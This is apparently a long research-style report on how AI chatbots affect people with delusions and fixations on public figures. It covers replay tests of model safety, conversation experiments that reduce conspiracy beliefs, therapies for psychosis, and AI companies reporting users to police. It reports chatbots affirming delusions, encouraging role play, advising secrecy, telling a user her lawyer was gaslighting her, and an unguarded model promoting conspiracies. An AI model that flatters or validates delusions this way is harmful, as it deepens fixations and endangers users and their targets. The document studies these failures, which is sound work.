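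The improvement has not been steady, since GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo. A model with a low score for delusional content can still be unsafe. Qwen3.5-9B, a small Chinese model, rarely joined in a delusion but discouraged harm in only 5.0% of the replies where the researchers looked for this, compared with 63.2% for GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed affection or a special bond in 27.0% of the relevant replies, about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Having GPT-5.4 reason for longer before answering made no clear difference.

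Replies got worse with longer histories. When the researchers put 350 earlier messages before an extract, the rate of failure to discourage self-harm in a suicidal user rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. As the history grew, GPT-5.4 also produced more delusional replies and discouraged violence less often. Delusional content rose by about four percentage points with each additional 100 messages, even after accounting for the amount already in earlier replies. Some conversations in the logs have more than a thousand messages, so a test on 20 probably makes every model look safer than it is.

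In another respect the test is harsh, because each model has to take over a conversation in which a different chatbot has already agreed that the user is a prophet or a genius. If GPT-5.4 had handled the conversation from the start and questioned the idea, the user might never have reached that point, or might have left for a more agreeable chatbot. A replay can't show which, because the user's messages are fixed.

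Developers can reduce the decline over long conversations, at least for a narrowly defined problem. Morrin and colleagues describe an OpenAI test of conversations about suicide and self-harm that ran to 40 turns. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave fewer desirable answers as the conversation grew longer, while the October version stayed fairly stable. However, talk of suicide is easier to recognise than a delusion about a minister's tie, and a model that learns to refuse abruptly may create other risks. Morrin and colleagues compare such a refusal to a therapist walking out when the conversation becomes difficult. They note that people who end psychotherapy early tend to do worse, though nobody has shown that a chatbot's refusal has the same effect.

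## Whether talking to a machine can weaken a fixed belief

A chatbot that stops agreeing with a delusion may do less harm, but the user may believe the delusion as firmly as before. The best evidence that a chatbot can weaken a belief comes from experiments on conspiracy theories, and those experiments were not designed to recruit people with psychosis. For delusions and hearing voices, the evidence comes from treatments run by clinicians.

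### Arguing with people about conspiracy theories

Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they found convincing and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo summarized each answer in one statement, which the person rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers kept people who gave a rating of at least 50 and randomly assigned them to discuss either the theory or an unrelated subject with the model. For discussions of the theory, they gave the model each person's reasons for believing it and instructed the model to talk the person out of it. The conversation had three rounds and took about eight minutes.

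Belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment, and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, 27% of people who had discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the controls, so most still leaned towards their theory, though less strongly. When the team questioned the first experiment's participants again after ten days and after two months, belief had not significantly recovered. If participants had lowered their ratings only to please the experimenters, the change would probably not have lasted.

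*Science*, which had published the study, warned readers in 2026 about problems with the study's data. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data in September 2026, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of 2,190, and belief still fell by about 20%. The figures of 16.8 and 12.3 points predate the correction and may change a little. The political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments of their own (*Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*).

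Other experiments have mostly found smaller effects. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, objected that the original participants had probably chosen theories that mattered little to them. The most popular subject was the assassination of President Kennedy, more than 60 years ago. Their own experiment tested theories about Covid-19. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, recruited people within days of two shootings of public figures, when a model had few established facts to use. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, repeated the original design with the newer GPT-5.2.

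| Theories discussed | Extra fall in belief compared with the control group (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Any theory, first experiment of 2024 | 16.8 |
| Any theory, second experiment of 2024 | 12.3 |
| Any theory, with GPT-5.2 | 13.1 |
| The attempt to kill Donald Trump in July 2024 | 7.0 |
| The killing of Charlie Kirk in September 2025 | 7.5 |
| Covid-19, when people knew they were talking to an AI | 7.9 |
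| Covid-19, when people thought they were talking to a human | 13.8 |

The label on the chatbot made a large difference in the Covid-19 experiment but none in a 955-person experiment reported in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025). Ballot and colleagues suggest that people have become warier of chatbots since then, especially on health.

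The experiment on the two shootings is the most relevant to a protection unit, and its follow-up results were mixed. Two months after the first attempt on Trump's life, people who had argued with the model were less likely to believe that the truth about a second attempt was being hidden. The conversations about Kirk had no such effect on beliefs about a later mass shooting. They also left support for political violence unchanged, although it was already so low that it could hardly have fallen.

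Like the views in ISD's tests, these theories are closer to overvalued beliefs than to delusions. Even prejudiced beliefs of this kind seem to weaken in conversation with an AI. In *Short dialogues with AI reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues had 1,224 believers talk to Claude 3.5 Sonnet or join one of two control groups. Arguing with the model reduced participants' belief in the theories and improved attitudes to Jews among those who were initially hostile.

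### Why facts mattered more than warmth

*Just the Facts* also tested what made the conversations work by removing one feature at a time. The standard conversation lowered belief by 10.9 points in this part of the study. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds made no clear difference, and neither did calling the exchange a debate or halving the length of the replies. When the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoning, it used stories and appeals to empathy instead, and belief fell by only 3.8 points. A single tailored message, without a conversation, achieved about 79% of the effect of a full dialogue.

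The comparisons could detect only large differences, so warmth may have helped a little. But a companion model's warmth evidently isn't enough to correct a false belief.

The same persuasive skill can also strengthen a belief. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised their belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. People found the model arguing for the theory more collaborative and its arguments better. Ordinary GPT-4o promoted conspiracies just as readily, but an instruction to use only accurate arguments cut the rise to 4.6 points. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them.

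### Why a delusion is a harder case

These conversations worked because of evidence, and a delusion is by definition held against clear evidence. That does not rule out an effect, because people with delusions can become less certain over time, and some come to doubt them. But there are practical reasons to expect a smaller effect.

Models are trained on thousands of pages about the Kennedy assassination and the moon landing, but nobody has written a rebuttal of Colin's belief about the tie. He would explain away old photographs of the minister wearing it. The experiments on the two shootings show that a model can have some effect with few facts. After the attempt on Trump, the model relied more on questions and on advice to wait for evidence. But the participants in these experiments were not defending a belief that they had been sent a private message.

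The belief also matters more to a fixated person. In the original experiments, the effect shrank to 5.8 points among people who called their theory extremely important to their view of the world, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 11 points. The replication with GPT-5.2 also found a smaller effect among people whose beliefs mattered more to them, but that difference could have been due to chance. The conversations also worked less well on people who distrusted AI, and a man who thinks the government is watching him may decide that the chatbot is part of the surveillance.

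The recruitment methods probably kept out many people with severe psychosis. Participants had to pass attention checks, and in *Just the Facts* an automated screen rejected incoherent answers, which would have excluded the chaotic letter-writers in the royal police files. Those who passed had one short conversation with a model whose only task was to change their minds, whereas Colin would be free to close the app as soon as it contradicted him.

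### AVATAR therapy

One established treatment for people with psychosis uses a digital figure. About a quarter of people with psychotic conditions continue to hear voices despite treatment, according to Craig, Rus-Calafell and colleagues (2018) in *AVATAR therapy for auditory verbal hallucinations in people with psychosis*. In AVATAR therapy, which the psychiatrist Julian Leff invented in 2008, the patient designs a face and a voice to represent the most distressing voice they hear, then talks to the figure on a screen.

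A therapist speaks as the avatar in real time, using software that alters the voice, and also talks to the patient as themselves. *It Felt Good to Be Able to Say That Out Loud* (2026), a study of patients' experiences, describes how the therapist and patient prepare for each dialogue and discuss it afterwards. At first the avatar repeats the hostile things the voice says, and the therapist encourages the patient to stand up to it. Later the avatar backs down and the patient gains power over it. The therapist decides when that happens, and can stop if the patient becomes too distressed. Nobody controlled Sarai in this way, and its discouraging replies to Chail were mixed with encouraging ones.

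The first large trial randomly assigned 150 people to AVATAR therapy or supportive counselling. After 12 weeks, the voices heard by people in AVATAR therapy had become considerably less frequent and less distressing than those heard by people in counselling. By 24 weeks, the AVATAR group had kept its gains, but the counselling group had partly caught up and the difference was no longer significant. Craig (2025) adds in *AVATAR therapy* that the trial took place at a single site, and that six sessions left little time to explore how the voice related to a patient's own history.

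A second trial involved 345 people at several centres. Its published plan, *Optimising AVATAR therapy for people who hear distressing voices*, described a comparison of six sessions, 12 sessions and usual treatment alone. Garety, Edwards and colleagues (2024) reported the results in *Digital AVATAR therapy for distressing voices in psychosis*. At 16 weeks, both forms of therapy had reduced distress more than usual treatment. The differences were 0.38 standard deviations for the short form and 0.58 for the long one. At 28 weeks, neither difference was statistically significant. The longer therapy also reduced how often people heard the voice, and that benefit remained at 28 weeks.

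The second trial's control group received no extra sessions, so some of the early benefit may have come from the therapist's attention. The trials also treated voices rather than delusions, although the therapy can address what a patient believes about the voice. They show that talking to an artificial character can help someone with psychosis when a trained person chooses its words, but they provide no evidence about a character controlled by a language model.

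### How clinicians talk with a deluded patient

Clinicians usually avoid the direct argument that worked on conspiracy theorists, because a patient who feels attacked may defend the belief harder or stop coming. Agreeing with the belief is no better, since the patient may take it as confirmation from a doctor.

A clinician seeing Colin would probably begin with how he feels. He is frightened and exhausted, and has lost his job and his sister's company. The clinician can say that this sounds hard without commenting on the tie. If Colin asks directly whether the tie is a message, the clinician might answer honestly that they see it differently but want to understand how he reached his conclusion.

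The next step is to ask about evidence. When did he first notice the tie? How sure is he, out of 100? Has the minister ever worn it when no letter was due? Could there be another explanation, even one he thinks unlikely? If Colin is willing, they might agree on a test, such as writing down the colour of the tie every day for a month, and agree beforehand what each result would mean, so that the result is harder to explain away.

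Much of the clinician's work would concern things other than the delusion. Poor sleep can make suspicious thoughts worse, and an isolated person has nobody to offer another view, so the clinician would ask how Colin is sleeping and whether he might ring his sister. Other questions would cover medication, drugs, thoughts of suicide and any plan to visit the minister again. Colin may accept help with sleeping long before he accepts that he has a delusion.

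### The dispute over cognitive therapy

Cognitive behavioural therapy for psychosis uses these techniques in a structured course of treatment, usually alongside medication. Researchers disagree about how well it works. *Cognitive–behavioural therapy for the symptoms of schizophrenia* (Jauhar and colleagues, 2014) pooled the results of randomised trials and found an effect size of 0.25 on delusions, hallucinations and related symptoms. This would put the average treated patient ahead of about 60% of the control group. In trials where the people rating the symptoms did not know who had received the therapy, the effect was close to nothing, at 0.08.

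Defenders of the therapy answer that it aims mainly to reduce distress, and that pooling many kinds of therapy hides the benefits of the more focused ones. Van der Gaag and colleagues (2014) analyzed only therapy tailored to the individual patient and found an effect size of 0.36 on delusions, but the effect was not statistically significant when the control group also received an active treatment.

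The best result for delusions comes from a more specialised programme. In the *Feeling Safe* trial, Freeman and colleagues (2021) assigned 130 people with persistent persecutory delusions to six months of either individual cognitive therapy or befriending, in which a therapist offers friendly conversation. Cognitive therapy reduced certainty in the delusion by about 11 points more than befriending did, on a 100-point scale. Trained psychologists took months to produce this change, which is about as large as the one GPT-4 Turbo produced in conspiracy theorists in eight minutes. The control groups differed, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that delusions are much harder to shift than conspiracy beliefs.

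### What a chatbot could do without a clinician

No trial published in 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested a chatbot based on a language model as a treatment for people with psychosis. In one of the nearest studies, *Exploring the potential of ChatGPT as a digital advisor*, 20 doctors and psychologists in training played patients in a crisis. They rated ChatGPT highly overall, but found its answers less appropriate in the psychosis scenario than in those about depression or difficulty adjusting to a stressful event. In another, *Large Language Models for Individualized Psychoeducational Tools for Psychosis*, Yilanli, McKay and colleagues (2026) evaluated GPT-4's answers to 20 questions that patients and families often ask. Neither study can show whether a deluded person would become less certain, or would keep talking to a chatbot that disagreed.

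A general model could still follow some of the clinical approach. It could acknowledge Colin's distress without endorsing the belief, say plainly that it has no evidence that the tie is a message, and avoid supplying new meanings for the colour green. It could ask how he has been sleeping, suggest that he ring his sister, and explain how to see a doctor. None of this requires a diagnosis, and it would all be reasonable even if Colin were well.

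Questions about evidence are riskier. A therapist asks them for an hour, watches how Colin reacts and changes the subject if he is becoming more convinced. A chatbot that asked him every night what else he had noticed could help him collect more reasons to believe the delusion. A model would probably do better to ask one or two such questions and then go back to talking about his sleep or his sister.

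Other parts of the work need a person. A model that sees only text can't detect that Colin has lost weight or is answering a voice he hears, and it has only his account of his housing appeal. A clinician can examine him, speak to his sister, prescribe and adjust medication, and arrange a home visit if he misses an appointment. Somebody also has to judge whether he is likely to travel to the minister's office again, and take responsibility for detaining him or leaving him at home.

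## When AI companies report users to the police

A company that runs a chatbot can ask the police to visit a user at home. OpenAI and Anthropic both report some users to the police when they seem likely to hurt someone, and police have made arrests as a result. In the best-documented cases, the users had written about gun violence, a former girlfriend and a sheriff's office. None of them is known to have been fixated on a public figure, but a threat against a minister would presumably go through the same process.

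### From an automated flag to a police report

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how the company handles a possible threat. Software scans conversations for signs of planned violence. Trained employees review what it flags, along with the surrounding conversation and any pattern in the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or, in a small number of cases, ask for a deeper investigation. Mental-health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. If OpenAI finds an imminent and credible risk to other people, it notifies the police. Banned users can appeal.

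OpenAI has treated danger to the user differently from danger to others. According to Mother Jones, it wrote in August 2025 that it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Some people are a danger to both themselves and others. Alex Taylor told ChatGPT that he wanted to kill Sam Altman, and later that he was dying that day. Under this policy, only the threat to Altman would have been a reason to call the police.

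Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, lets the company give personal data to the police if it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or to property. *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the clause. As written, it is broader than OpenAI's rule because it includes property and doesn't require the harm to be imminent. Both companies set a stricter standard when a government asks them for data. Anthropic requires a warrant, subpoena or similar order unless an emergency may lead to imminent physical harm or death, and OpenAI (2026) makes a similar exception for danger of death or serious injury.

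Published figures show little about how often AI companies report users to the police. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) counts 11.4 million banned accounts in the first half of 2026. Users filed 398,000 appeals, and Anthropic overturned 42,000 bans. These totals cover every kind of violation, so they don't show how many people had threatened someone. Anthropic also publishes the number of requests it receives from governments, and it recorded no emergency requests in the second half of 2025. But that count leaves out reports Anthropic makes on its own initiative, as Tom's Hardware points out in a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Reports Florida Woman's Claude 'Diary' Threat to Law Enforcement* (2026). Outsiders can't tell how many users Anthropic reports or how many of those users turn out to be dangerous.

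Accounts that employers pay for may get much less scrutiny. More than 9 million people use ChatGPT under business plans, and an AI industry source told Mother Jones that AI companies often sell such plans by promising to examine conversations only in exceptional circumstances. OpenAI reserves the right to monitor these accounts for safety, but the source thought there was often "a total blind spot". This could make threats of workplace violence harder to detect.

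Companion apps are harder to monitor because much of what people write on them is role play. A reviewer who believed what Chail told his Replika companion about killing the Queen would have had eight days to warn the police. But the chatbot had already suggested role play to him, so a reviewer could easily have mistaken the message for more of it. The reviewer would have needed evidence from outside the role play, such as the receipt for his crossbow.

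### The account OpenAI banned before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged a ChatGPT user who had been describing scenarios involving gun violence. Mother Jones reports that employees debated whether to tell the police, but company leaders decided the case did not meet the threshold of a "credible and imminent" risk. OpenAI banned the account. On 10 February 2026 its owner, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar, killed two relatives at home. She then killed five children and an educator at a secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, before killing herself.

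OpenAI later told Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, that it had seen no credible and imminent planning in the account. That may be true, since the attack was more than seven months away, but nobody has published the messages from June, so outsiders can't judge how specific they were. A company that waits until violence is imminent will miss people at an early stage, when a doctor or threat assessor would have the most time to help. The Fixated Threat Assessment Centre in London, by contrast, can take on a letter-writer who shows no sign of acting soon.

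The authorities would already have known of Van Rootselaar if OpenAI had reported her. She had been hospitalized involuntarily, and police had gone to her home in 2023 after she started a fire while high on hallucinogenic mushrooms. At one point they took guns from the house. Those guns were later returned, but officials say she used different ones in the attack. Officers could have combined OpenAI's information with what they already knew and asked for a new psychiatric assessment. They might also have done nothing, or found too little to act on.

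The ban did not keep her off ChatGPT. After the attack, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account, but it remains unclear what for. An experienced threat assessor told Mother Jones that people often get round bans, and described one person who did so, used a chatbot to write threatening material and sent it to victims from at least ten email accounts. A banned person may also move to another chatbot, which can leave the company knowing less about them. Losing a persona they love could give someone a new grievance. Taylor, who already believed that OpenAI had murdered Juliet, might have taken a real ban as proof.

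OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for reporting users to the police. Ann O'Leary, its vice-president of global policy, explained in an open letter that a user might pose an imminent risk without telling ChatGPT the target, means and timing of an attack. The Logic quotes the company as saying that, under its new procedure, it would report the account it banned in June 2025.

O'Leary's letter came about two weeks after the shooting, but Global News reports that she said the company had improved its criteria "several months ago". If so, the more flexible rule was probably in place before the attack, and OpenAI had not used it to review the accounts it had already banned. Solomon said the company would now apply its new standards to old cases, but BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting* reports that a spokesperson did not specifically confirm this.

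A teenager in Texas spent hours asking ChatGPT to create scenarios in which he shot teachers and classmates, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation that Mother Jones summarises. OpenAI's leaders also decided not to report him to the authorities, and he is not known to have hurt anyone. He may still have needed help, and a report might have got it for him. But in June 2025, OpenAI's employees had to distinguish Van Rootselaar from users like him without knowing, as readers of her messages now do, what she would go on to do.

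### Two arrests in Florida

In May 2026, OpenAI made an emergency disclosure about Darren Zhou, a 25-year-old man from Palm Beach County, which the FBI passed to the county sheriff's office (Colton, 2026, *Man Flagged by ChatGPT Pleads Guilty in Stalking Case*). Over about two months, Zhou had allegedly told ChatGPT that he planned to kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend and then kill himself. He named weapons he claimed to have bought and described tracking her movements. A deputy who read the messages saw "a pattern of rehearsal and planning", according to a Palm Beach Post report quoted by The Daily Wire.

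Detectives also had anonymous messages that the woman had saved from someone harassing her, and details in them matched Zhou. Without this evidence, Zhou could more easily have argued that he was only fantasising. OpenAI handed over his messages to ChatGPT but not its replies, so the deputy could not see whether ChatGPT had encouraged him. It is unclear when OpenAI's software first flagged him, so he may have been writing about the plan for weeks before anyone at the company read his messages.

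On 13 August, Zhou pleaded guilty to making written threats, aggravated stalking and unlawful use of a communication device. The judge withheld adjudication, which in Florida means the court does not enter a formal conviction, and imposed eight years' probation, two of them with a GPS ankle monitor. Zhou may not contact the woman or own weapons. He must attend a programme for domestic abusers, complete a mental health evaluation and follow any treatment it recommends. As with the man who blamed a phone mast for his daughter's cancer, the criminal case provided a way into treatment. It is too early to know whether the sentence will keep the woman safe.

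In September, Anthropic reported a 30-year-old woman in Lee County, Florida, to the police after its software flagged her messages to Claude and a human team reviewed them. Dellinger (2026), in *Florida Woman Arrested Following Conversation With Claude That Allegedly Included ‘Threats’*, quotes two of the messages from the arrest report. At 5.10 a.m. on 26 September, she allegedly wrote that she was going to "shoot up the sheriff's" immediately. Twenty hours later, she allegedly wrote that this was the last chance, that she was done and that she had bought a new gun that day. Deputies detained her at home without incident. According to the sheriff, she later said that she used AI like a diary.

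Constantin reports that prosecutors charged her with a felony on 30 September and that the court appointed a public defender and scheduled her arraignment for 2 November. The offence carries up to 15 years in prison. The allegations are unproven in the published accounts, and it is unclear from them whether she had a gun or why she was angry with the sheriff's office. Her first message promised an immediate attack, but she had evidently not attacked anyone 20 hours later, which suggests that the message was not literally true. Her second message still gave Anthropic a reason to worry, because people about to attack sometimes write as if they have run out of options.

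The charge may also depend on who could read her messages. TechSpot's *Florida woman used Claude as a diary* (2026) explains that the law applies to a threat made in a way that lets another person view it. Her lawyer could argue that she was writing to a machine, and prosecutors could answer that Anthropic's staff can read flagged conversations, as they did here. If the court agreed with prosecutors, the company's safety system would help make a private outburst a crime. A London nurse and detective who received the same messages would want to know whether she was ill and what she wanted from the sheriff, which would be useful to know even if the charge failed.

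### Most alarms would be false

Cases that lead to an arrest can make detection look more accurate than it is. Suppose a company has 1,000,000 users, 20 of whom will approach someone they are fixated on. Its software flags 90% of those 20 and 0.1% of everyone else. Employees review every flag, keeping 90% of the correct ones and dismissing 95% of the false ones. About 16 of the remaining flags would be correct and about 50 would be false.

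| Stage | Flagged users who will approach | Flagged users who will not | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the software | 18 | About 1,000 | 1.8% |
| After human review | 16 | About 50 | 24% |

The software is very accurate in this example, yet more than 98% of its flags are wrong because so few users are going to approach anyone. Human review helps a great deal, but the company would still report about three harmless people for every one who will approach someone, and it would miss four of the 20 who will. Most approaches end without violence, so the share of reports that prevent an attack would be much smaller still.

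Twenty in a million is probably too high for approaches to public figures. By Farnham's estimate, about 500 of the London centre's referrals in 2021 involved an approach, or roughly seven per million people in the UK. With seven such users per million instead of 20, about one software flag in 160 would be correct. No company has published its system's error rates, so the real figures could be better or worse than these.

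A company could try flagging illness instead of danger. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of its users show signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 700 people in this example. Even if they included all 20 people who will make an approach, which is very unlikely, the police would need to know about under 3% of the 700. But many of the other 680 might benefit from seeing a doctor, so a flag could justify offering help even when it doesn't justify sending police. Psychiatrists at the fixated threat centres favour treating the whole group for the same reason.

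The 700 are still not easy to identify. OpenAI's figure counts people whose messages show possible signs of illness, but a novelist, someone joking or a worried sister describing Colin's symptoms might write similar messages. A company scanning all its users would also be screening a far healthier population than the fixated threat centres do, so it would make more mistakes.

Reviewers can reduce false alarms by waiting for more evidence, but sometimes there is too little time. Before the shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, the alleged gunman had written to ChatGPT about suicide, asked what happens to school shooters in court and asked when the student union was busiest. Mother Jones reports that he asked about the safety catch on his gun three minutes before he began firing. That question was the clearest sign of an attack, but it came too late for human review. The earlier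 questions were less alarming individually, and a company would have had to consider them together.

### Who would want the police called

In lawsuits filed in California in April 2026, victims of the Tumbler Ridge shooting and their families allege that OpenAI knew Van Rootselaar was planning an attack and made a "conscious decision not to warn authorities", Mother Jones reports. These claims are untested. British Columbia has also sued OpenAI and Altman, according to TechSpot, alleging that the company could have prevented the shooting.

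The calculation about false alarms is only a partial answer to the families, because it is mainly an argument against forwarding every software flag to the police. By the time OpenAI's employees were debating whether to report Van Rootselaar, they had set aside most of the harmless users, and one more report would have been very little extra work for the company. Private victims are also at greater risk than politicians when a company doesn't report a threat, because politicians have protection officers. OpenAI's report gave the police details of a plan that Zhou's former girlfriend may not have known about. The San Francisco woman who asked OpenAI to ban her former boyfriend says she never learned what the company did with her complaint.

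*People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement*, by Al-Sibai, describes how many users objected when OpenAI disclosed its reporting policy in August 2025. Critics quoted no error rates, but their concern about the consequences of an error is reasonable. Storyboard18 warns of "swatting", in which a false report sends armed police to an innocent person's home. Someone who got into Colin's account could cause this by typing a few threats. Even an accurate report can lead to harm. Police were called to help Alex Taylor, and they shot him after he ran at them with a knife.

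Michael German, a former FBI agent and civil liberties advocate, told Mother Jones that this kind of monitoring produces "lots of false alarms" and that police have often mishandled the reports. But he thinks companies should be liable if their products encourage people to do harm. Such liability would pressure companies to change what their chatbots say to all users, rather than only report more people.

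Monitoring may also affect people who are never reported. Some psychiatric patients use chatbots to talk through problems, and the prospect of a police visit could make them stop. The effect could be worse for people with persecutory delusions. A man who believes that strangers are reading his thoughts would be partly right, since strangers may read what he types, and a chatbot that denied this would mislead him. At best, a model could tell him truthfully who may read his messages and when, without suggesting that anyone is singling him out.

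Canada's government has considered making companies report threats. CFJC Today's *Federal officials express ‘disappointment’ after OpenAI meeting over B.C. shooting* reports that ministers were disappointed after their first meeting with OpenAI. The authorities promised national reporting requirements. BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* quotes two academics who urged caution. Polsky asked how far private companies "should be compelled to work on behalf of the state", and Zajko warned that laws passed in response to a horrific crime may not prevent others like it. If a company could be fined for failing to report a user but not for reporting a harmless one, it would have good reason to send the police many of the thousand false flags in the example.

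### What a referral to a doctor would need

Suppose Colin tells a chatbot that the minister's tie is a message, that he has barely slept for a week and that he will wait outside the constituency office again on Friday. He makes no threats. Reporting him to the police would be hard to justify under OpenAI's rule, and probably under Anthropic's too, but he plainly needs to see a doctor. To arrange that, the company would have to solve several problems that a police report avoids or leaves to the police.

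To refer a user to a psychiatric clinic, the company would first have to establish who he is. An account may contain an email address and payment details, but people use false names and share accounts. The police can trace someone from such details and visit him, whereas a clinic would usually need a name and date of birth to find his records. The company would also need to know where he lives, since psychiatric services cover particular areas. Asking everyone who uses a chatbot for a home address would create a large store of sensitive data to help very few people.

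The legal basis is weaker as well. The companies' emergency exceptions cover death and serious injury, and Colin's lack of sleep is neither. Anthropic's broader wording about serious harm to "any person" could include harm to the user, but it only permits disclosure and does not oblige a hospital to act on the information. European law also gives health data extra protection. Colin's consent would remove most of these difficulties. A model could ask whether he wanted to contact a doctor and help him write a message describing his symptoms, which he could then send. This would not help if he refused, and people with delusions often do not think they are ill.

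In Britain, the obvious person to receive the referral would be Colin's family doctor. A company's warning would most plausibly go through the police to the London centre, whose nurses could telephone the surgery without anyone arresting him. The police would have to treat the warning as a health matter. If he were preoccupied with a former girlfriend instead of a minister, he would need a different service. In either case, the local psychiatric team might have no bed for him.

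The last requirement is staff who can judge what they are reading. OpenAI already consults mental-health experts about difficult cases, but these experts see only what the person typed. They can't ask Colin's sister whether he is eating, or check whether he has been in hospital before. London's staff had the opposite problem with Valdo Calocane. They could see his police records, but his account of the voices was in his medical notes. A useful referral would combine the chats with police and medical records, but a company should not hold all three. It would make more sense for the company to send a short extract to clinicians, who could ask for more if their own records raised concerns.

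### Crisis lines and trusted contacts

NYU Center on Tech Policy's *Between 988 and 911* proposes a way to keep help for people in crisis separate from reports to the police. Under this proposal, companies should report credible, specific and imminent threats of serious violence to the police after a human has reviewed them. They could decide how to respond to worrying messages that are not clearly illegal, and could direct people in crisis to 988, the American suicide and crisis line. Each company would have to publish a policy on violent users and follow it, but would have no general duty to monitor conversations.

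Requiring companies to publish a policy would help outsiders hold them to their own rules, especially if the companies also published how many people they reported and what the police found. A drawback is that the proposed threshold for calling the police is harder to meet than OpenAI's current one, which no longer depends on a user naming the target, means and timing. According to OpenAI, the June 2025 messages contained no credible and imminent planning. If so, the proposal would have let the company decide whether to report the Tumbler Ridge case.

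Crisis lines also depend on the person wanting help. Someone who is suicidal and frightened may ring one, and a chatbot can make this easier by giving the number at the right moment. Colin sees no reason to ring because he believes he has finally heard from the minister, and he would regard a suggestion to call 988 as a change of subject.

A friend or relative might have more influence. In April 2026, OpenAI announced that adults would soon be able to choose a trusted contact, whom it would notify if the user seemed to need additional support. It already had a similar arrangement for teenagers, whose parents may get an alert about signs of acute distress but can't read the conversations. Notifying a trusted contact doesn't require a diagnosis or a police officer, and the user has agreed to it in advance. An alert might have prompted Taylor's father to seek help sooner.

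The people who most need a trusted contact may be the least likely to name one. Chail hid his plan from his family, and the Danish student's chatbot advised him to keep his ideas from people who did not understand him. Colin would have to name his sister while they were still on good terms, and keep her as his contact after she told him the tie meant nothing. A relative may also be the person at risk. Taylor punched his father for contradicting him about the AI, so a company would have to consider whether notifying the contact could endanger them.

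## How a companion model might affect each kind of fixation

Nobody has directly tested how a companion model affects people with different kinds of fixation, so the predictions below are inferences from related evidence. Each comes with an observation that would count against it.

The same agreeable reply could affect people differently depending on what they want from the public figure. These invented replies show the contrast.

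| What the person wants or believes | Reply likely to strengthen the fixation | Reply that might weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| Redress for a wrong | "They rejected your appeal because you're getting close to the truth." | "That was the last appeal. What would help you now?" |
| A relationship | "She posted that song for you." | "She doesn't know you. That post went to all her followers." |
| Safety from a persecutor | "The minister could well be behind the helicopters." | "That sounds frightening. I have no evidence that the minister is involved." |
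| Recognition as a royal or a saviour | "Your Majesty, your people are waiting." | "I don't believe you are the king, and the guards at the gate are armed." |
| Help | "Only the prime minister can save you. Write again." | "The council's housing team deals with this. Shall we fill in its form?" |

### People with a grievance

Aggrieved people often present themselves as victims fighting back against a stronger opponent, and James and colleagues note that the fight can give them a satisfying sense of power. A companion model could prolong the fight by treating every rejection as a new wrong, and it can also suggest the next opponent and draft the claim. Querulants already treat rejections as new wrongs without a chatbot's help. *From Querulous to Suicidal* recounts that Casper, writing in Germany in 1857, described people who began with one lawsuit against one enemy, then accused more and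 more people and called every judge who ruled against them biased.

An American insurer alleges that ChatGPT did something like this. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a claim against Nippon Life, and her lawyer told her she could not reopen it. According to Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire*, she uploaded their correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being "gaslighted", or manipulated into doubting her own judgement. ChatGPT answered that she was. She fired her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write her own filings, 74 in all across two lawsuits, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT-Drafted Legal Filings Could Drown Unprepared Companies*. Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI Foundation et al* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that the insurer should pursue the people who misuse ChatGPT. If the allegation is true, a chatbot helped to discredit the adviser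 who had told Dela Torre to stop, though she was not fixated on a public figure.

A model might do better by helping querulants use their persistence constructively. In Zurich, police and forensic specialists visit people who seem at risk of becoming violent, usually by appointment and with their consent. *Bedrohungsmanagement* (Guldimann, Brunner and Habermeyer, 2021), an account of this work, describes stamina as a strength that querulants use destructively. A model could help with one appeal that has a deadline, and ask beforehand what the user will do if it fails.

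Flattery from a chatbot would probably make an aggrieved person's campaign last longer and reach more people. Among the aggrieved, long campaigns and the use of many channels were both associated with approaching the public figure, so flattery might also lead to more visits. The prediction about length and reach would be wrong if aggrieved people who used flattering chatbots didn't persist longer or write to more recipients than similar people who used none.

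Shouting at a chatbot might also replace some angry letters, though probably not many. Only three of the 126 people James and colleagues studied had made threats mainly to vent. Far more had wanted to upset the recipient, and a chatbot is a poor substitute for a minister they can imagine being upset.

### People who want a relationship

James and colleagues describe clumsy suitors as generally insensitive to signs that their attention is unwelcome. A suitor may read a signed photograph from a singer's fan club as encouragement. A chatbot could tell him directly that the singer does not know him, and repeat it whenever he asks.

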